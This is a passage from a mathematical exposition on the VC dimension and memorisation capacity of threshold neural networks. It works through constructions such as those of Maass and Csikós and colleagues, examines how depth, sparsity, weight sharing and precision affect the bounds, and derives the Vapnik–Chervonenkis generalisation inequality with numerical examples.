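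Maass's network has binary inputs in three groups, of sizes n, n and log n, where n is a power of two. In each point to be shattered, exactly one input in each group is 1, so three positions (p, q, s) describe the point, and there are n² log n such points. For fixed p and q, the labels of the log n points form one of n possible binary strings. A labelling of all the points is thus an n × n table whose entry in row p and column q is one of these strings.

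An integer weight between 1 and n can represent one entry of the table, but the difficulty is reading it. If a unit has weights v₁, …, vₙ on the q group, its weighted sum over that group is v_q, because only the q-th input is 1. With weights 1, 2, …, n on the p group, the sum over that group is p. One threshold unit can test whether p ≥ v_q and another whether p ≤ v_q. Both output 1 only when p = v_q.

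For each string i and column q, a weight v(i, q) stores the row p where string i appears in column q, and a pair of units checks whether the current row is p. This works only if every string occurs exactly once in each column, so each column must be a permutation of the n strings. An arbitrary table may not meet this condition, because strings can repeat within a column.

Maass removes the repetitions by writing each string as the bitwise exclusive or of two others. For example, if a column has the string 01 in two rows, we can write it as 00 ⊕ 01 in one row and 01 ⊕ 00 in the other, so that neither the left-hand strings nor the right-hand strings repeat. We fill in the rows one at a time. After r rows, the next left-hand string must avoid the r already used and at most r more that would make the right-hand string repeat. There are n strings in total, so one is always free while r is less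 than n/2. One pair of permutations therefore covers the top half of each column, and another pair covers the bottom half.

The second hidden layer extracts the bits. For each permutation and each string i, at least one of the two units in the corresponding pair always outputs 1, and both do so only for the string in the current row. There are n/2 strings with a 1 in position s, so the outputs of their pairs add up to n/2 + 1 if the current string is one of them and n/2 otherwise. A threshold unit can distinguish these sums. For each position s, four units cover the two halves of the table and the two ways an exclusive or can equal 1. The output unit computes the OR of all 4 log n units.

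The four permutations in each column require 4n² stored numbers. Each number appears in two units, so 8n² weights depend on the labelling. Including the fixed ones, the network has at most 17n² connections, and it shatters n² log n points. Each adjustable weight has log n bits, so there are eight adjustable bits for each independent label.

For n = 1,024, the network shatters 10,485,760 points. It has 16,861,344 connections and 8,275 thresholds, for a total of about 16.9 million weights. The closed formula 2W log(eN) gives an upper bound of about 488 million. The tighter formula W log(2eN log(eN)) gives about 326 million, which is 31 times the lower bound.

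At this size the network shatters only 0.62 points per weight, so it is not a counterexample to the idea that d ≤ W. Because W is slightly more than 16n², the construction shatters more than W points only when log n is at least 17. At n = 2^17, it shatters about 292 billion points with 275 billion weights. If we fix the weights that do not depend on the labelling, only 8n² remain adjustable, and the construction shatters more points than it has adjustable weights from n = 512.

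The result applies to many ordinary architectures. Maass proves that a fully connected layered network with n inputs has VC dimension of order n² log n if it has two or more hidden layers, a total number of units proportional to n, a first hidden layer whose size is a fixed fraction of n, and at least 4 log n units in the second. Setting the unneeded weights in such a network to zero leaves a smaller copy of the construction. Since W is of order n², the upper bound of order W log W can be improved by at most a constant factor for these networks.

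In *On the VC-Dimension of Depth Four Threshold Circuits*, Sakurai (1993) narrows the range of possible constants for circuits of depth four with n inputs and h threshold units. For large h, the largest VC dimension of such a circuit is at most about (h²/3 + nh) log h and at least about half of (h²/4 + nh) log h. The upper bound is at most 8/3 times the lower bound.

### One hidden layer is enough

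Maass's construction needs two hidden layers, but the logarithm also appears with one. If each of k hidden units marks a half-space and the output unit computes OR, the network computes the union of the k half-spaces. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that such unions have VC dimension at most of order nk log k, and asked whether the logarithm was necessary. In *Tight Lower Bounds on the VC-dimension of Geometric Set Systems* (2019), Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii proved that it is necessary whenever n is at least 4. In the meantime, several papers in learning theory had assumed a bound of order nk.

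The proof starts with a large collection of boxes in n/2 dimensions such that, for any subset of them, there are k points that hit every box in the subset and miss all the others. Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach (2016) supplied these boxes in *New Lower Bounds for epsilon-Nets*.

When k is a power of two, we can obtain such boxes in the plane by a series of binary choices. We divide a square into k horizontal strips and put one point in each. In the first round, we pair the points in neighbouring strips and choose which point of each pair goes in the left half of the square and which in the right. Each half then contains k/2 points. In the next round, we repeat this within each half, pairing points that are adjacent in height, and we continue until every point has its own column. This takes log k rounds with k/2 free choices in each, or (k/2) log k choices in total.

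For each choice, take the box that spans the left half of the current column and the range of heights reserved for the lower point of the pair. This box contains exactly one point if the lower point goes left, and none if it goes right. Since the choices are independent, we can place k points to hit any subset of the (k/2) log k boxes and miss the rest. In n/2 dimensions, with n even, we keep the height as one coordinate and make separate choices for each of the other n/2 − 1 coordinates, which gives (n/2 − 1)(k/2) log k boxes.

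Csikós and colleagues then exchange the roles of points and boxes. After moving everything to positive coordinates, they turn a box with sides [a₁, b₁], [a₂, b₂], … into the point (a₁, 1/b₁, a₂, 1/b₂, …), which has n coordinates. A point q lies in the original box exactly when aᵢ ≤ qᵢ and 1/bᵢ ≤ 1/qᵢ for every i. Equivalently, the new point lies in the box with sides [0, q₁], [0, 1/q₁], [0, q₂], [0, 1/q₂], …. The k points therefore become k boxes with a corner at the origin, and the union of k such boxes can contain any subset of the new points and none of the others.

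It remains to replace these corner boxes by half-spaces. Only the order of the values in each coordinate matters for a corner box, so we can stretch the coordinates until each value is more than n times the next smaller one. Consider a corner box with sides [0, c₁], …, [0, cₙ], where each cᵢ is one of the stretched values, and the half-space

x₁/c₁ + x₂/c₂ + … + xₙ/cₙ ≤ n.

For a point inside the box, every term is at most 1, so the point lies in the half-space. For a point outside the box, some term is greater than n, so the point lies outside the half-space. The box and the half-space therefore contain the same points of the set, and the union of k half-spaces shatters the set.

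With n = 10 and k a power of two, the construction shatters 2k log k points, and the network has 12k + 1 weights.

| Hidden units k | Weights W | Points on the curve, 10k + 1 | Points from boxes, 2k log k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 385 | 321 | 320 |
| 64 | 769 | 641 | 768 |
| 128 | 1,537 | 1,281 | 1,792 |
| 1,024 | 12,289 | 10,241 | 20,480 |

A network of ordinary size, with 128 hidden units, already has a VC dimension greater than its number of weights, whereas Maass's construction needs 275 billion weights to achieve this. The best of the simple upper bounds for the 128-unit network is about 19,264, nearly eleven times the lower bound. For large n and k, the construction gives about (W/4) log k points and the leading term of the upper bound is W log N, which leaves an uncertainty of about a factor of four. For the running network, where k = 5, the boxes give only 16 points and the curve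 gives a much better bound.

The VC dimension of unions of k half-spaces has no logarithmic factor in two or three dimensions. Csikós and colleagues report that Blumer and colleagues showed it to be exactly 2k + 1 for half-planes, and that Dobkin and Gunopulos proved an upper bound of 4k in three dimensions. Neither figure is an upper bound for networks with two or three inputs, because an output unit with adjustable weights can compute many functions besides OR.

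The logarithmic factor in the lower bound was already known for networks with a general output unit. In another 1993 paper, Sakurai gave lower bounds for networks with one hidden layer and real inputs. Kowalczyk used them to show that the VC dimension of these networks can exceed a fixed multiple of W. Csikós and colleagues show that the logarithmic factor does not require adjustable output weights.

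Exact values remain difficult to determine even for very simple unions. *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead, 2025) proves that the VC dimension is 5 for unions of two lines in the plane and 9 for unions of three. If no three points are on a line, k lines can cover at most 2k of them, which would give 4 and 6. The larger values come from sets in which several points lie on the same line.

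### The best set, typical sets and every set

The VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of points. To tell whether a network can memorise a particular data set, a user needs results about typical sets, or about every set that satisfies some condition. The answers are quite different for the network in the running example.

| Requirement | Largest number of points |
|---|---|
| All labellings of every set of distinct points | 6 |
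| All labellings of every set in general position | 51 |
| Half of the labellings of almost every set (Cover's capacity) | 51 to 102 |
| All labellings of at least one set (VC dimension) | 51 to 329 |

The network can fit any labels on six distinct points, because five parallel hyperplanes can separate the points along a direction in which their coordinates all differ. It cannot fit alternating labels on seven points on a line, because those labels change six times and each of the five hidden units changes its output at most once along the line. For points in general position, the limit is exactly 51, since Kowalczyk's result shows that the network can fit any labels on every such set of 51 points, and it cannot fit every labelling of 52 points along the curve.

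Cover's capacity for a single threshold unit is two points per weight, which is twice its VC dimension. Kowalczyk extended the upper limit to networks by counting labellings along the curve. We can choose the label of the first of m points freely and then choose where the labels change, up to nk times. This gives

2 [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, nk)]

labellings, the same number as for a single unit with nk inputs. It is half of all labellings when m = 2(nk + 1). Kowalczyk also shows that, when points are drawn at random from a suitable continuous distribution, there is a positive probability of getting a set with exactly this number of labellings. The capacity therefore lies between nk + 1 and 2(nk + 1), so for large n and k it is at most about two points per weight.

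This definition of capacity requires the network to produce half of the labellings with probability 1, so a rare arrangement of points is enough to lower it. Most random sets could allow more labellings than points on the curve do. Kowalczyk leaves open whether the curve is the worst case, but takes Sakurai's results as evidence that it is.

For networks with many hidden units, the order reverses, and the VC dimension is larger than the capacity by a factor of about log k. With ten inputs and 2,048 hidden units, for example, the box construction shatters 45,056 points, while the capacity is at most 40,962. Kowalczyk suggests that guarantees based on capacity might be more realistic than those based on the VC dimension.

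Baum also asked in 1988 whether deeper threshold networks could memorise m points with only about √m units. A network with one hidden layer needs about m/n hidden units for points in general position. In *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, Vershynin (2020) showed that deep networks can memorise m points on the unit sphere, each pair at least δ apart, with e^(1/δ²) + √m units, up to logarithmic factors. For δ = 0.1, however, the term e^(1/δ²) is about 2.7 × 10^43.

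Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, replaced this term with 1/δ. Their network has about 1/δ + √m units and n/δ + m weights, again up to logarithmic factors, and the points no longer have to lie on a sphere. It can produce every labelling of every set of m points with the required separation. This condition neither implies general position nor follows from it, since well-separated points can all lie on one hyperplane and points in general position can be arbitrarily close together.

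The main obstacle is that threshold units discard distances. If two points are on the same side of every hyperplane in the first layer, no later layer can tell them apart. Rajput and colleagues therefore begin with random hyperplanes through the origin. If two points are separated by an angle of at least δ, such a hyperplane passes between them with probability at least δ/2π. For s hyperplanes, the union bound limits the probability that some pair remains together to

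C(m, 2) (1 − δ/2π)^s.

When this is less than 1, some choice of s hyperplanes gives every point a different binary code. For 1,000 points at least 0.1 radians apart, 818 hyperplanes are enough. In general, for m points at least δ radians apart, it is enough for s to be of order (log m)/δ.

The next layers compress these codes to a number of bits proportional to log m, which keeps the factor 1/δ out of later layers. Further layers expand the codes to about √m log² m bits so that the points fall into groups whose codes are linearly independent. A single threshold unit can produce any labelling of linearly independent vectors, so about √m units can handle one group each, and the output unit combines their results.

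The logarithmic factors matter in practice. The full bound on the number of units contains the term √m log² m. With all constants set to 1, this term exceeds m/n for a network with ten inputs until m reaches about 40 million. For smaller sets in general position, the slicing construction with one hidden layer may need fewer units.

The upper bound on the VC dimension gives a lower bound on the number of weights a threshold network needs to shatter even one set of m points. Such a network satisfies m ≤ 2W log(eN), so W must be at least m/(2 log(eN)). The construction of Rajput and colleagues uses on the order of m log² m weights when δ is not too small, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. This limit does not apply to networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive sums on unchanged. Koyuncu (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation*,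 reports that they need only about √m weights, up to logarithmic factors.

The number of units needed in the first layer is less clear. Baum described a set of m points for which every threshold network, however deep, needs at least m/n first-layer units, but the points in that set are only about 1/m apart. Rajput and colleagues prove that some sets with separation δ require about 1/√δ first-layer units, up to a logarithmic factor, when m lies between roughly n²/δ and (1/δ)^(n/2). Their construction uses about 1/δ, so the best dependence on δ is still unknown.

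## How width, depth, input dimension and weight precision enter

The upper bound 2W log(eN) depends on an architecture only through its number of weights W and its number of computation units N. In a fully connected layered network with n inputs and layers of k₁, k₂, …, k_L units,

W = (n + 1)k₁ + (k₁ + 1)k₂ + … + (k_(L−1) + 1)k_L.

The input dimension appears only in the first term, so each extra input adds k₁ weights. In the running network, an eleventh input adds 5 weights, which raises the closed formula from 491 to 531 and the lower bound kn + 1 from 51 to 56. Adding a sixth hidden unit instead adds 12 weights and raises them to 620 and 61. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the product of their widths, so doubling the width of every hidden layer in a deep network roughly quadruples W, while doubling the number of layers only doubles it.

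### Why depth drops out for threshold units

A network with ten inputs and a single hidden layer of 110 units has 1,321 weights and 111 computation units. So does one with ten inputs and ten hidden layers of 11 units, and the closed formula therefore gives a bound of 21,762 for both. When the layers are wider, a deep network needs fewer units than a shallow one to reach the same number of weights, W. Three hidden layers of 95 units and one hidden layer of 1,615 units both give 19,381 weights, but the bounds are about 372,000 and 469,000. The shallow network has the larger bound because it has more units, but the effect is limited because the number of units enters only through a logarithm.

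Depth has no effect of its own because, in the product argument, each unit contributes a factor that depends on how many inputs it has, not on where they come from. In the region count of Bartlett and colleagues, the outputs of threshold units are constant within a region of weight space, so the weighted sums in the next layer depend only on that layer's own weights. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the larger of 0 and its weighted sum, so its output still varies with its weights within a region. The sums in the next layer then contain products of weights from both layers, and the count has to include the earlier weights again.

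For ReLU networks the exponent W in the growth bound becomes W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L, where Wᵢ is the number of weights in the first i layers. Dividing this sum by W gives what Bartlett and colleagues call the effective depth, which is 1.9 for the shallow network with 1,321 weights and 6.4 for the deep one. Their theorem gives these upper bounds:

| Hidden units | One layer of 110 | Ten layers of 11 |
|---|---|---|
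| Threshold | 17,762 | 17,771 |
| ReLU | 34,068 | 137,741 |

A first-layer weight enters the ReLU sum L times and an output weight only once, so weights near the input raise the bound most.

### Extracting bits from a weight

The VC dimension does depend on depth, because a single real number can encode many labels and later layers can extract them. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov construct such a network in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, using threshold units and identity units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged.

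Let q of the weights, a₁, …, a_q, be binary fractions with b bits each. The network has one group of q inputs and another of b inputs, and in each point to be shattered exactly one input per group is 1. Each point therefore corresponds to a pair (i, j), and its label should be the j-th bit of aᵢ. An identity unit with weights a₁, …, a_q on the first group outputs aᵢ. The next layers read its bits one at a time. If c is the current number, the next bit is 1 exactly when c ≥ 1/2, and the network passes on 2c minus that bit. For example, 0.1011 in binary is 0.6875, so the first bit is 1 and the network passes on 0.375. The second bit is 0, which leaves 0.75, the third is 1, which leaves 0.5, and the fourth is 1. The last layers use the second group of inputs to select the j-th bit.

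The network has 2b layers and q + 10b − 7 weights, and it shatters all qb points. With q = 1,000 and b = 100, it shatters 100,000 points with 1,993 weights. A network with 1,993 weights and only threshold units has at most 1,993 units, so its VC dimension is at most 49,440 at any depth. Threshold units cannot output the remainder, 2c minus the bit, and Maass's construction, which uses no identity units, recovers only log n bits from each weight.

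ReLU units can do both jobs. They leave the remainder unchanged because it is never negative, and steep combinations of them imitate a threshold on any finite set of points. Bartlett and colleagues sped up the reading by extracting r bits in each block of five layers. A block divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r parts and tests which part contains the number, using roughly (11 + r)2^r weights. When r is half of log(W/L), the blocks fit within the weight limit and the network shatters on the order of WL log(W/L) points.

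They also proved that bit extraction cannot do better. A network that reads the last bit of a b-bit integer must switch its output 2^b − 1 times as the integer goes from 0 to 2^b − 1. A piecewise-linear network with one input, L layers and W weights computes a function with at most (CW/L)^L linear pieces, for some constant C, so b is at most of order L log(W/L).

### Bounds for other types of unit

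The table lists the orders of growth of the best bounds. Some networks of the given size reach a lower bound, but not necessarily all.

| Units | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | W | W |
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| Piecewise linear, including ReLU | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL² + WL log W, and also WN | WL log(W/L) |
| Sigmoid | (WN)² | WL |

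For piecewise-linear units, the two bounds have the same order unless L is nearly as large as W. For threshold units, the constant is also fairly well known. Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* gives a lower bound of roughly half of W log k and an upper bound of W log k, where k is the number of hidden units. These bounds differ by a factor of two, compared with a factor of four for the box construction.

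The gap between upper and lower bounds is much wider for sigmoid units, where no known construction comes near the order of the upper bound. Karpinski and Macintyre, in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, also count regions of weight space, but exponentials define the boundaries. The bound they use on the number of connected pieces of such sets contains a factor of about 2^((WN)²/2). For the running network with sigmoid units, the leading term of their VC-dimension bound is 133,590, compared with 491 for threshold units.

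Some smooth increasing functions that look much like sigmoids give an infinite VC dimension, so smoothness alone does not guarantee a finite one. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) gives a broad sufficient condition. Roughly, it excludes operations that can oscillate without limit, such as a sine on the whole real line. Any fixed architecture that meets the condition has finite VC dimension, including transformers with a fixed sequence length. The theorem gives no rate, so it cannot replace the bounds in the table.

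### Threshold networks with identity units

Adding identity units to a threshold network makes the VC dimension depend on depth again. Koiran and Sontag's *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* showed that such mixed networks can shatter on the order of W² points, far more than either type of unit allows alone. The same is true of sigmoid networks, because a sigmoid can approximate both types of unit. With large weights it approximates a threshold unit, and with very small weights it is almost linear around a point where its slope is not zero.

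Anyone who applies 2W log(eN) to a network should therefore check that every computation unit outputs one of two values. The product argument allows direct connections from the inputs to later layers, because the data points are fixed. But even a single layer of units that output a weighted sum in the middle of a network invalidates the proof, because the sum carries the values of adjustable weights into later layers. The bounds for piecewise-linear units then apply instead.

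### Counting functions on binary inputs

When the inputs are binary, a network can compute only finitely many functions. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, define the capacity C of an architecture as the base-2 logarithm of that number. This differs from Cover's capacity, which counts points. Writing k₀ for the number of inputs n, their formula for fully connected layered threshold networks is

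C ≍ Σ min(k₀, …, kᵢ) kᵢ kᵢ₊₁, summed over i = 0, …, L − 1,

where ≍ means equality up to constant factors that do not depend on the architecture. As an upper bound, the formula holds with constant 1 whenever the input layer and every hidden layer have at least four units. The lower bound requires that no layer be too small compared with the logarithm of the sizes of later layers.

For the running network, the sum is 10 × 10 × 5 + 5 × 5 × 1 = 525, so it computes at most 2^525 functions of ten binary inputs. The layers are too small for the lower bound to apply. Using Cover's count for the hidden units and the exact number of output functions reduces the exponent to 412. The term n² for each unit is more accurate when n is large. The logarithm of Xie's count for a single unit is about n² − log(n!) + 1 bits, which is less than 1% below n² for 1,000 inputs.

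Since d is at most log|H| for any finite class H, d ≤ C. In the other direction, Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding*, apply the Sauer–Shelah lemma to all 2^n binary inputs at once, which gives

2^d ≤ 2^C ≤ C(2^n, 0) + C(2^n, 1) + … + C(2^n, d).

The right-hand side is at most 2^(nd) when d is at least 3, so d lies between C/n and C. For the running network, the upper bound is 412, which is weaker than the 329 from counting dichotomies. In general, C is at most n times the number of connections, so the upper bound C improves on 2W log(eN) only when n is smaller than about 2 log(eN), or when a narrow layer makes C much smaller than that maximum.

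The proof of the lower bound on C must show that different hidden layers produce different outputs. With one hidden layer of k units, where k is a power of two, Baldi and Vershynin reserve log k of the n inputs as an address and assign each hidden unit its own address. A hidden unit computes a threshold function of the remaining inputs when the address matches its own, and outputs 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit can do this on binary inputs. The output unit computes OR, so the network can compute any k threshold functions of n − log k inputs, one for each address.

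The same device gives a lower bound on the VC dimension. Each of the k functions shatters n − log k + 1 points independently of the others, so the network shatters k(n − log k + 1) binary points. With 100 inputs and 64 hidden units, the network has 6,529 weights and shatters 6,080 points, whereas Baum and Haussler's bound of kn/4 gives only 1,600. Four of the five hidden units in the running network shatter 36 binary points in this way.

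### Bottlenecks

The capacity formula takes a minimum because a narrow layer limits every layer after it. If an earlier layer has only s units, later units receive at most 2^s different input vectors, so a unit with k inputs has at most about sk bits of capacity instead of k².

A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a capacity of at most 2,010,000 bits. Cutting the first hidden layer to 10 units lowers this limit to 100,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 111,000 bits. The output unit still has 100 inputs, but its contribution to the limit falls from 10,000 bits to 1,000. Cutting the second hidden layer to 10 units instead leaves the first term at 1,000,000 bits, and the limit is 1,100,100 bits.

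Bottlenecks also restrict networks with real inputs. In a network with ten inputs and 100 hidden layers of 11 units, the 11 hyperplanes of the first layer divide the input space into at most 2,047 regions. Once the first layer's labels are fixed, the other 99 hidden layers and the output unit can produce at most 2^2047 labellings, however many weights they have. Multiplying this by Cover's count for the first layer gives a VC dimension of at most 3,093. A single hidden layer of 1,100 units has the same W and N, and the box construction shows that it shatters at least 20,480 points. The order W log W therefore describes the largest VC dimension at a given size, and a deep, narrow network can have a much smaller one.

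Baldi and Vershynin conclude that shallow networks generally compute more functions than deep ones. This conclusion depends partly on holding the number of units constant. If a fixed number of units, including the inputs, is divided equally among more layers, the capacity falls as the inverse square of the number of layers, but the number of connections falls too. With a fixed number of connections, depth does not reduce capacity in their formula as long as no hidden layer is narrower than the input.

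### Sparse networks

Many training methods set some weights to zero. If the positions of the zeros are fixed before training, W counts only the remaining weights. If training chooses the positions, the class includes every sparse network that training could have selected.

Baum and Haussler handle this by multiplying the growth bound by the number of possible choices. Suppose the original architecture has N′ units and E′ connections, with N′ ≤ E′, and training leaves at most N units and E connections, so that W = E + N. There are at most (N′)^N (E′)^E choices, which is at most (E′)^W. Hence

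Π(m) ≤ (NE′em/W)^W,

and the same calculation as before gives d ≤ 2W log(eNE′).

For example, suppose training reduces a network from 1,000 units and 1,000,000 connections to 500 units and 10,000 connections. The bound for the full network is about 22.8 million. The bound for the sparse network is about 219,000 if the remaining connections were fixed in advance and 637,000 if they were chosen during training. Choosing them during training therefore raises the bound by a factor of 2.9, but it is still 36 times smaller than the bound for the full network.

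Baum and Haussler call their count crude, and it is easy to improve. The surviving connections determine which units survive, and there are at most (eE′/E)^E ways to choose the connections, so the choice contributes about 8.1 bits per connection here instead of 19.9. Solving the resulting inequality numerically gives a bound of about 237,000.

### Shared weights

In a convolutional layer, many units apply the same weights to different parts of the input. Suppose u units in one layer share v weights, including the threshold. On m points they act as a single threshold unit applied to um inputs, so they contribute at most (eum/v)^v labellings. Averaging over all such groups, as in the earlier proof, again gives the bound (Nem/W)^W on the total number of labellings, where N is the number of units and W is the number of distinct weights. The bound 2W log(eN) therefore holds with this W.

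A network might apply a filter with 25 weights and a threshold at 1,000 positions and feed all 1,000 results to an output unit. If each position has its own weights, the network has 27,001 weights, counting thresholds, and a VC-dimension bound of about 616,000. Sharing the filter's weights across positions reduces the number of weights to 1,027 and the bound to about 23,400. If the output unit is also a fixed OR, only the filter's 26 weights are adjustable and the bound falls to 593.

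That is still almost 23 points per weight, because the number of positions remains inside the logarithm. *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks* (2022) shows that the VC dimension can grow with the number of positions. It gives two-parameter families of networks, with one convolutional layer and one pooling layer, whose VC dimension is infinite when the filter applies at infinitely many positions.

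The argument requires weights to be shared only within a layer. If successive layers reuse the same weights, each layer divides the weight space again and the exponents add up, so the bound again depends on depth. The repeated threshold unit of Doron-Arad and colleagues, for example, has n weights and a VC dimension of order n². Sharing also has a different effect on bounds that use the size of the weights. In the norm-based analysis of *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024), arbitrary sharing does not improve the guarantee, although some sharing schemes do as well as convolution.

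### Weights of limited precision

If each weight and threshold is stored in b bits, a network can compute at most 2^(bW) functions, so d ≤ bW. For the running network, 8-bit weights give a bound of 488, which is looser than the earlier bound of 329. Five bits give 305, and one bit, as in binarised networks trained on images, gives 61. For a threshold network with 1,000 units, the best simple formula gives a bound of about 15.9 points per weight, and 8-bit weights reduce it to 8, about half.

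This limit can be combined with the other adjustments. With shared weights, W again counts only the distinct weights. In the sparse example, 8-bit weights contribute 84,000 bits and the choice of connections adds at most 80,865 more, giving a bound of about 165,000.

The bound bW holds for any type of unit, so it does not depend on depth for ReLU networks either. The network with ten hidden layers of 11 ReLU units has a bound of 137,741 with real weights and 10,568 with 8-bit weights. Bit extraction is consistent with this, since reading b labels from a weight requires it to have at least b bits.

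## Turning the VC dimension into a guarantee on risk

For a finite class H, the probability of a gap above ε between training error and risk is at most 2|H| exp(−2mε²). For a threshold network with real weights, the growth function Π(m) cannot directly replace |H| in this bound, because two networks that agree on all m training inputs may still have different risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by comparing the training error with the error on a second sample instead of with the risk.

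### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality

Draw m independent examples from any distribution. The probability that some function in the class has a training error and a risk that differ by more than ε is at most

4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8).

The second sample appears only in the proof, and nobody has to collect it. Suppose that the first sample is a bad one, so that some function h has a gap above ε. Choose one such h. The choice depends only on the first sample, so h is a fixed function as far as the second sample is concerned. Its error rate on m new examples has variance at most 1/(4m), and by Chebyshev's inequality it differs from the risk by more than ε/2 with probability at most 1/(mε²). This is at most 1/2 when m ≥ 2/ε². So whenever the first sample is bad, there is at least an even chance that the error rates of h on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. Hence

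P(some gap between training error and risk exceeds ε) ≤ 2 P(some gap between the two samples exceeds ε/2).

If m is smaller than 2/ε², the bound 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8) is above 3 and therefore true of any probability.

Next, we pair the first example of one sample with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, we toss a fair coin to decide whether the two examples swap places. All 2m examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the swaps don't change the probability of any event. We can therefore hold the 2m examples fixed and calculate the probability over the coin tosses alone. Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all (2m)! orderings of the examples. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Symmetrization. Pessimistic VC inequality* use the coin tosses instead, which makes the last step easier.

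Once the 2m examples are fixed, the only relevant property of a function is the set of examples it mislabels. Each dichotomy of the 2m inputs determines one such set, so there are at most Π(2m) sets, however many functions the class contains.

For one of these sets, a pair contributes 0 to the difference between the samples if the function mislabels both of its examples or neither. Otherwise it contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. The difference between the two error rates is the average of these m independent contributions. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds ε/2 in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/8). The exponent is 16 times smaller than in the bound on the difference between a single function's error rate and its risk. One factor of 4 comes from replacing ε with ε/2, and the other from contributions that range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

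The union bound over Π(2m) sets gives 2 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8), and the factor of 2 from the first step completes the proof. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the uniform deviation bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

|training error − risk| ≤ √( 8 (ln Π(2m) + ln(4/δ)) / m ).

If the VC dimension d is finite, ln Π(2m) is at most d ln(2em/d) for m ≥ d/2, so the bound on the gap between true and empirical risk tends to zero as m grows.

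The proof needs only the average number of dichotomies of 2m random inputs, whereas Π(2m) is the largest number for any 2m inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that, for a given distribution, the largest gap tends to zero if and only if the average logarithm of the number of dichotomies of m random inputs, divided by m, tends to zero. If the inputs have a probability density, averaging does not reduce the count for the hidden units of the running network, because random inputs are then in general position and Cover's count is the same for every such set.

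### What the inequality assumes

The coin-toss argument is valid only if the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study what is possible when the new examples come from a different distribution, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic model trained on patients elsewhere. If all the observed populations are alike and the new one is different, no amount of data from the observed ones guarantees a low error on the new one. They therefore set a weaker goal. On any new population, the learned classifier's error should be not much higher than the largest error there among the functions in the class that have error at most β on every observed population.

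If some function has error at most α on each of k observed populations, with α < β, this goal requires about kdβ/(β − α)² examples, where d is the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is about 40kd examples. If the comparison functions may fail on 1% of the populations, 100 replaces k. In the worst case, labelled examples from the new population do not reduce these numbers until there are enough of them to learn from on their own.

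The architecture must also be fixed before anyone looks at the data, since Π counts the dichotomies of one class. The labels may be noisy, and the training algorithm may be anything, including one that does not minimise the training error. If the algorithm does minimise it and every gap is at most ε, the risk of the selected network is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no larger than that of the best network in the class, which is at most the best network's risk plus ε. The selected network's risk is therefore within 2ε of the smallest risk that the architecture can achieve.

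### The guarantee for the running network

The network in our running example has W = 61 and N = 6, so its growth bound gives ln Π(2m) ≤ 61 ln(2Nem/W) = 61 ln(0.5347m). At 95% confidence, ln(4/δ) = ln 80, or about 4.38. With 10,000 examples, ln Π(2m) is at most 523.6, and the gap is guaranteed to be at most √(8 × 528.0/10,000), or about 0.65.

The table also gives the gap from two other bounds on Π(2m). One uses Cover's count for the hidden units and the 94,572 functions the output unit can compute. The other uses only the Sauer–Shelah lemma and the bound d ≤ 329.

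| Examples | Gap from (2Nem/W)^W | Gap from Cover's count | Gap from d ≤ 329 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.59 | above 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.16 |

The last column is the worst, although 329 is the best available upper bound on the VC dimension. The lemma allows Π(2m) to grow like the 329th power of m. The product of the units' growth functions grows only like the 50th power, since each of the five hidden units contributes a polynomial of degree 10 and the output unit contributes a constant. It is therefore better to put a bound on the growth function directly into the inequality than to convert it into a VC dimension first.

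The bound in the first column is vacuous below about 3,750 examples. Multiplying the number of examples by ten divides the gap by about 2.8, slightly less than √10, because the growth bound also increases. The gap depends much less on the confidence level; at 100,000 examples, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the gap only from 0.231 to 0.233.

### Small training error

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that an error rate can have, which occurs when the risk is 1/2. For a function with risk p, the training error has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m), which is much smaller when p is near zero. Vapnik's relative-deviation inequality takes advantage of this by dividing the gap by √p. Write q for the training error and let

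λ = 4 (ln Π(2m) + ln(4/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies p − q ≤ √(λp). Solving for p gives

p ≤ q + √(λq) + λ.

When q is well above λ, the middle term dominates the gap, which shrinks roughly like √(d/m). When q is zero, only λ remains, and the gap shrinks roughly like d/m.

For networks that make no training errors, the swapping argument gives an even better constant. Suppose that a function with risk above ε labels the whole first sample correctly. If m ≥ 8/ε, it makes at least εm/2 errors on the second sample with probability at least 1/2. Now hold the 2m examples fixed and toss the coins. All the errors end up in the second sample only if every coin for a pair with an error falls the right way, which has probability at most 2^(−εm/2). The probability that such a function exists is therefore at most 2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2), so that, with probability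 at least 1 − δ,

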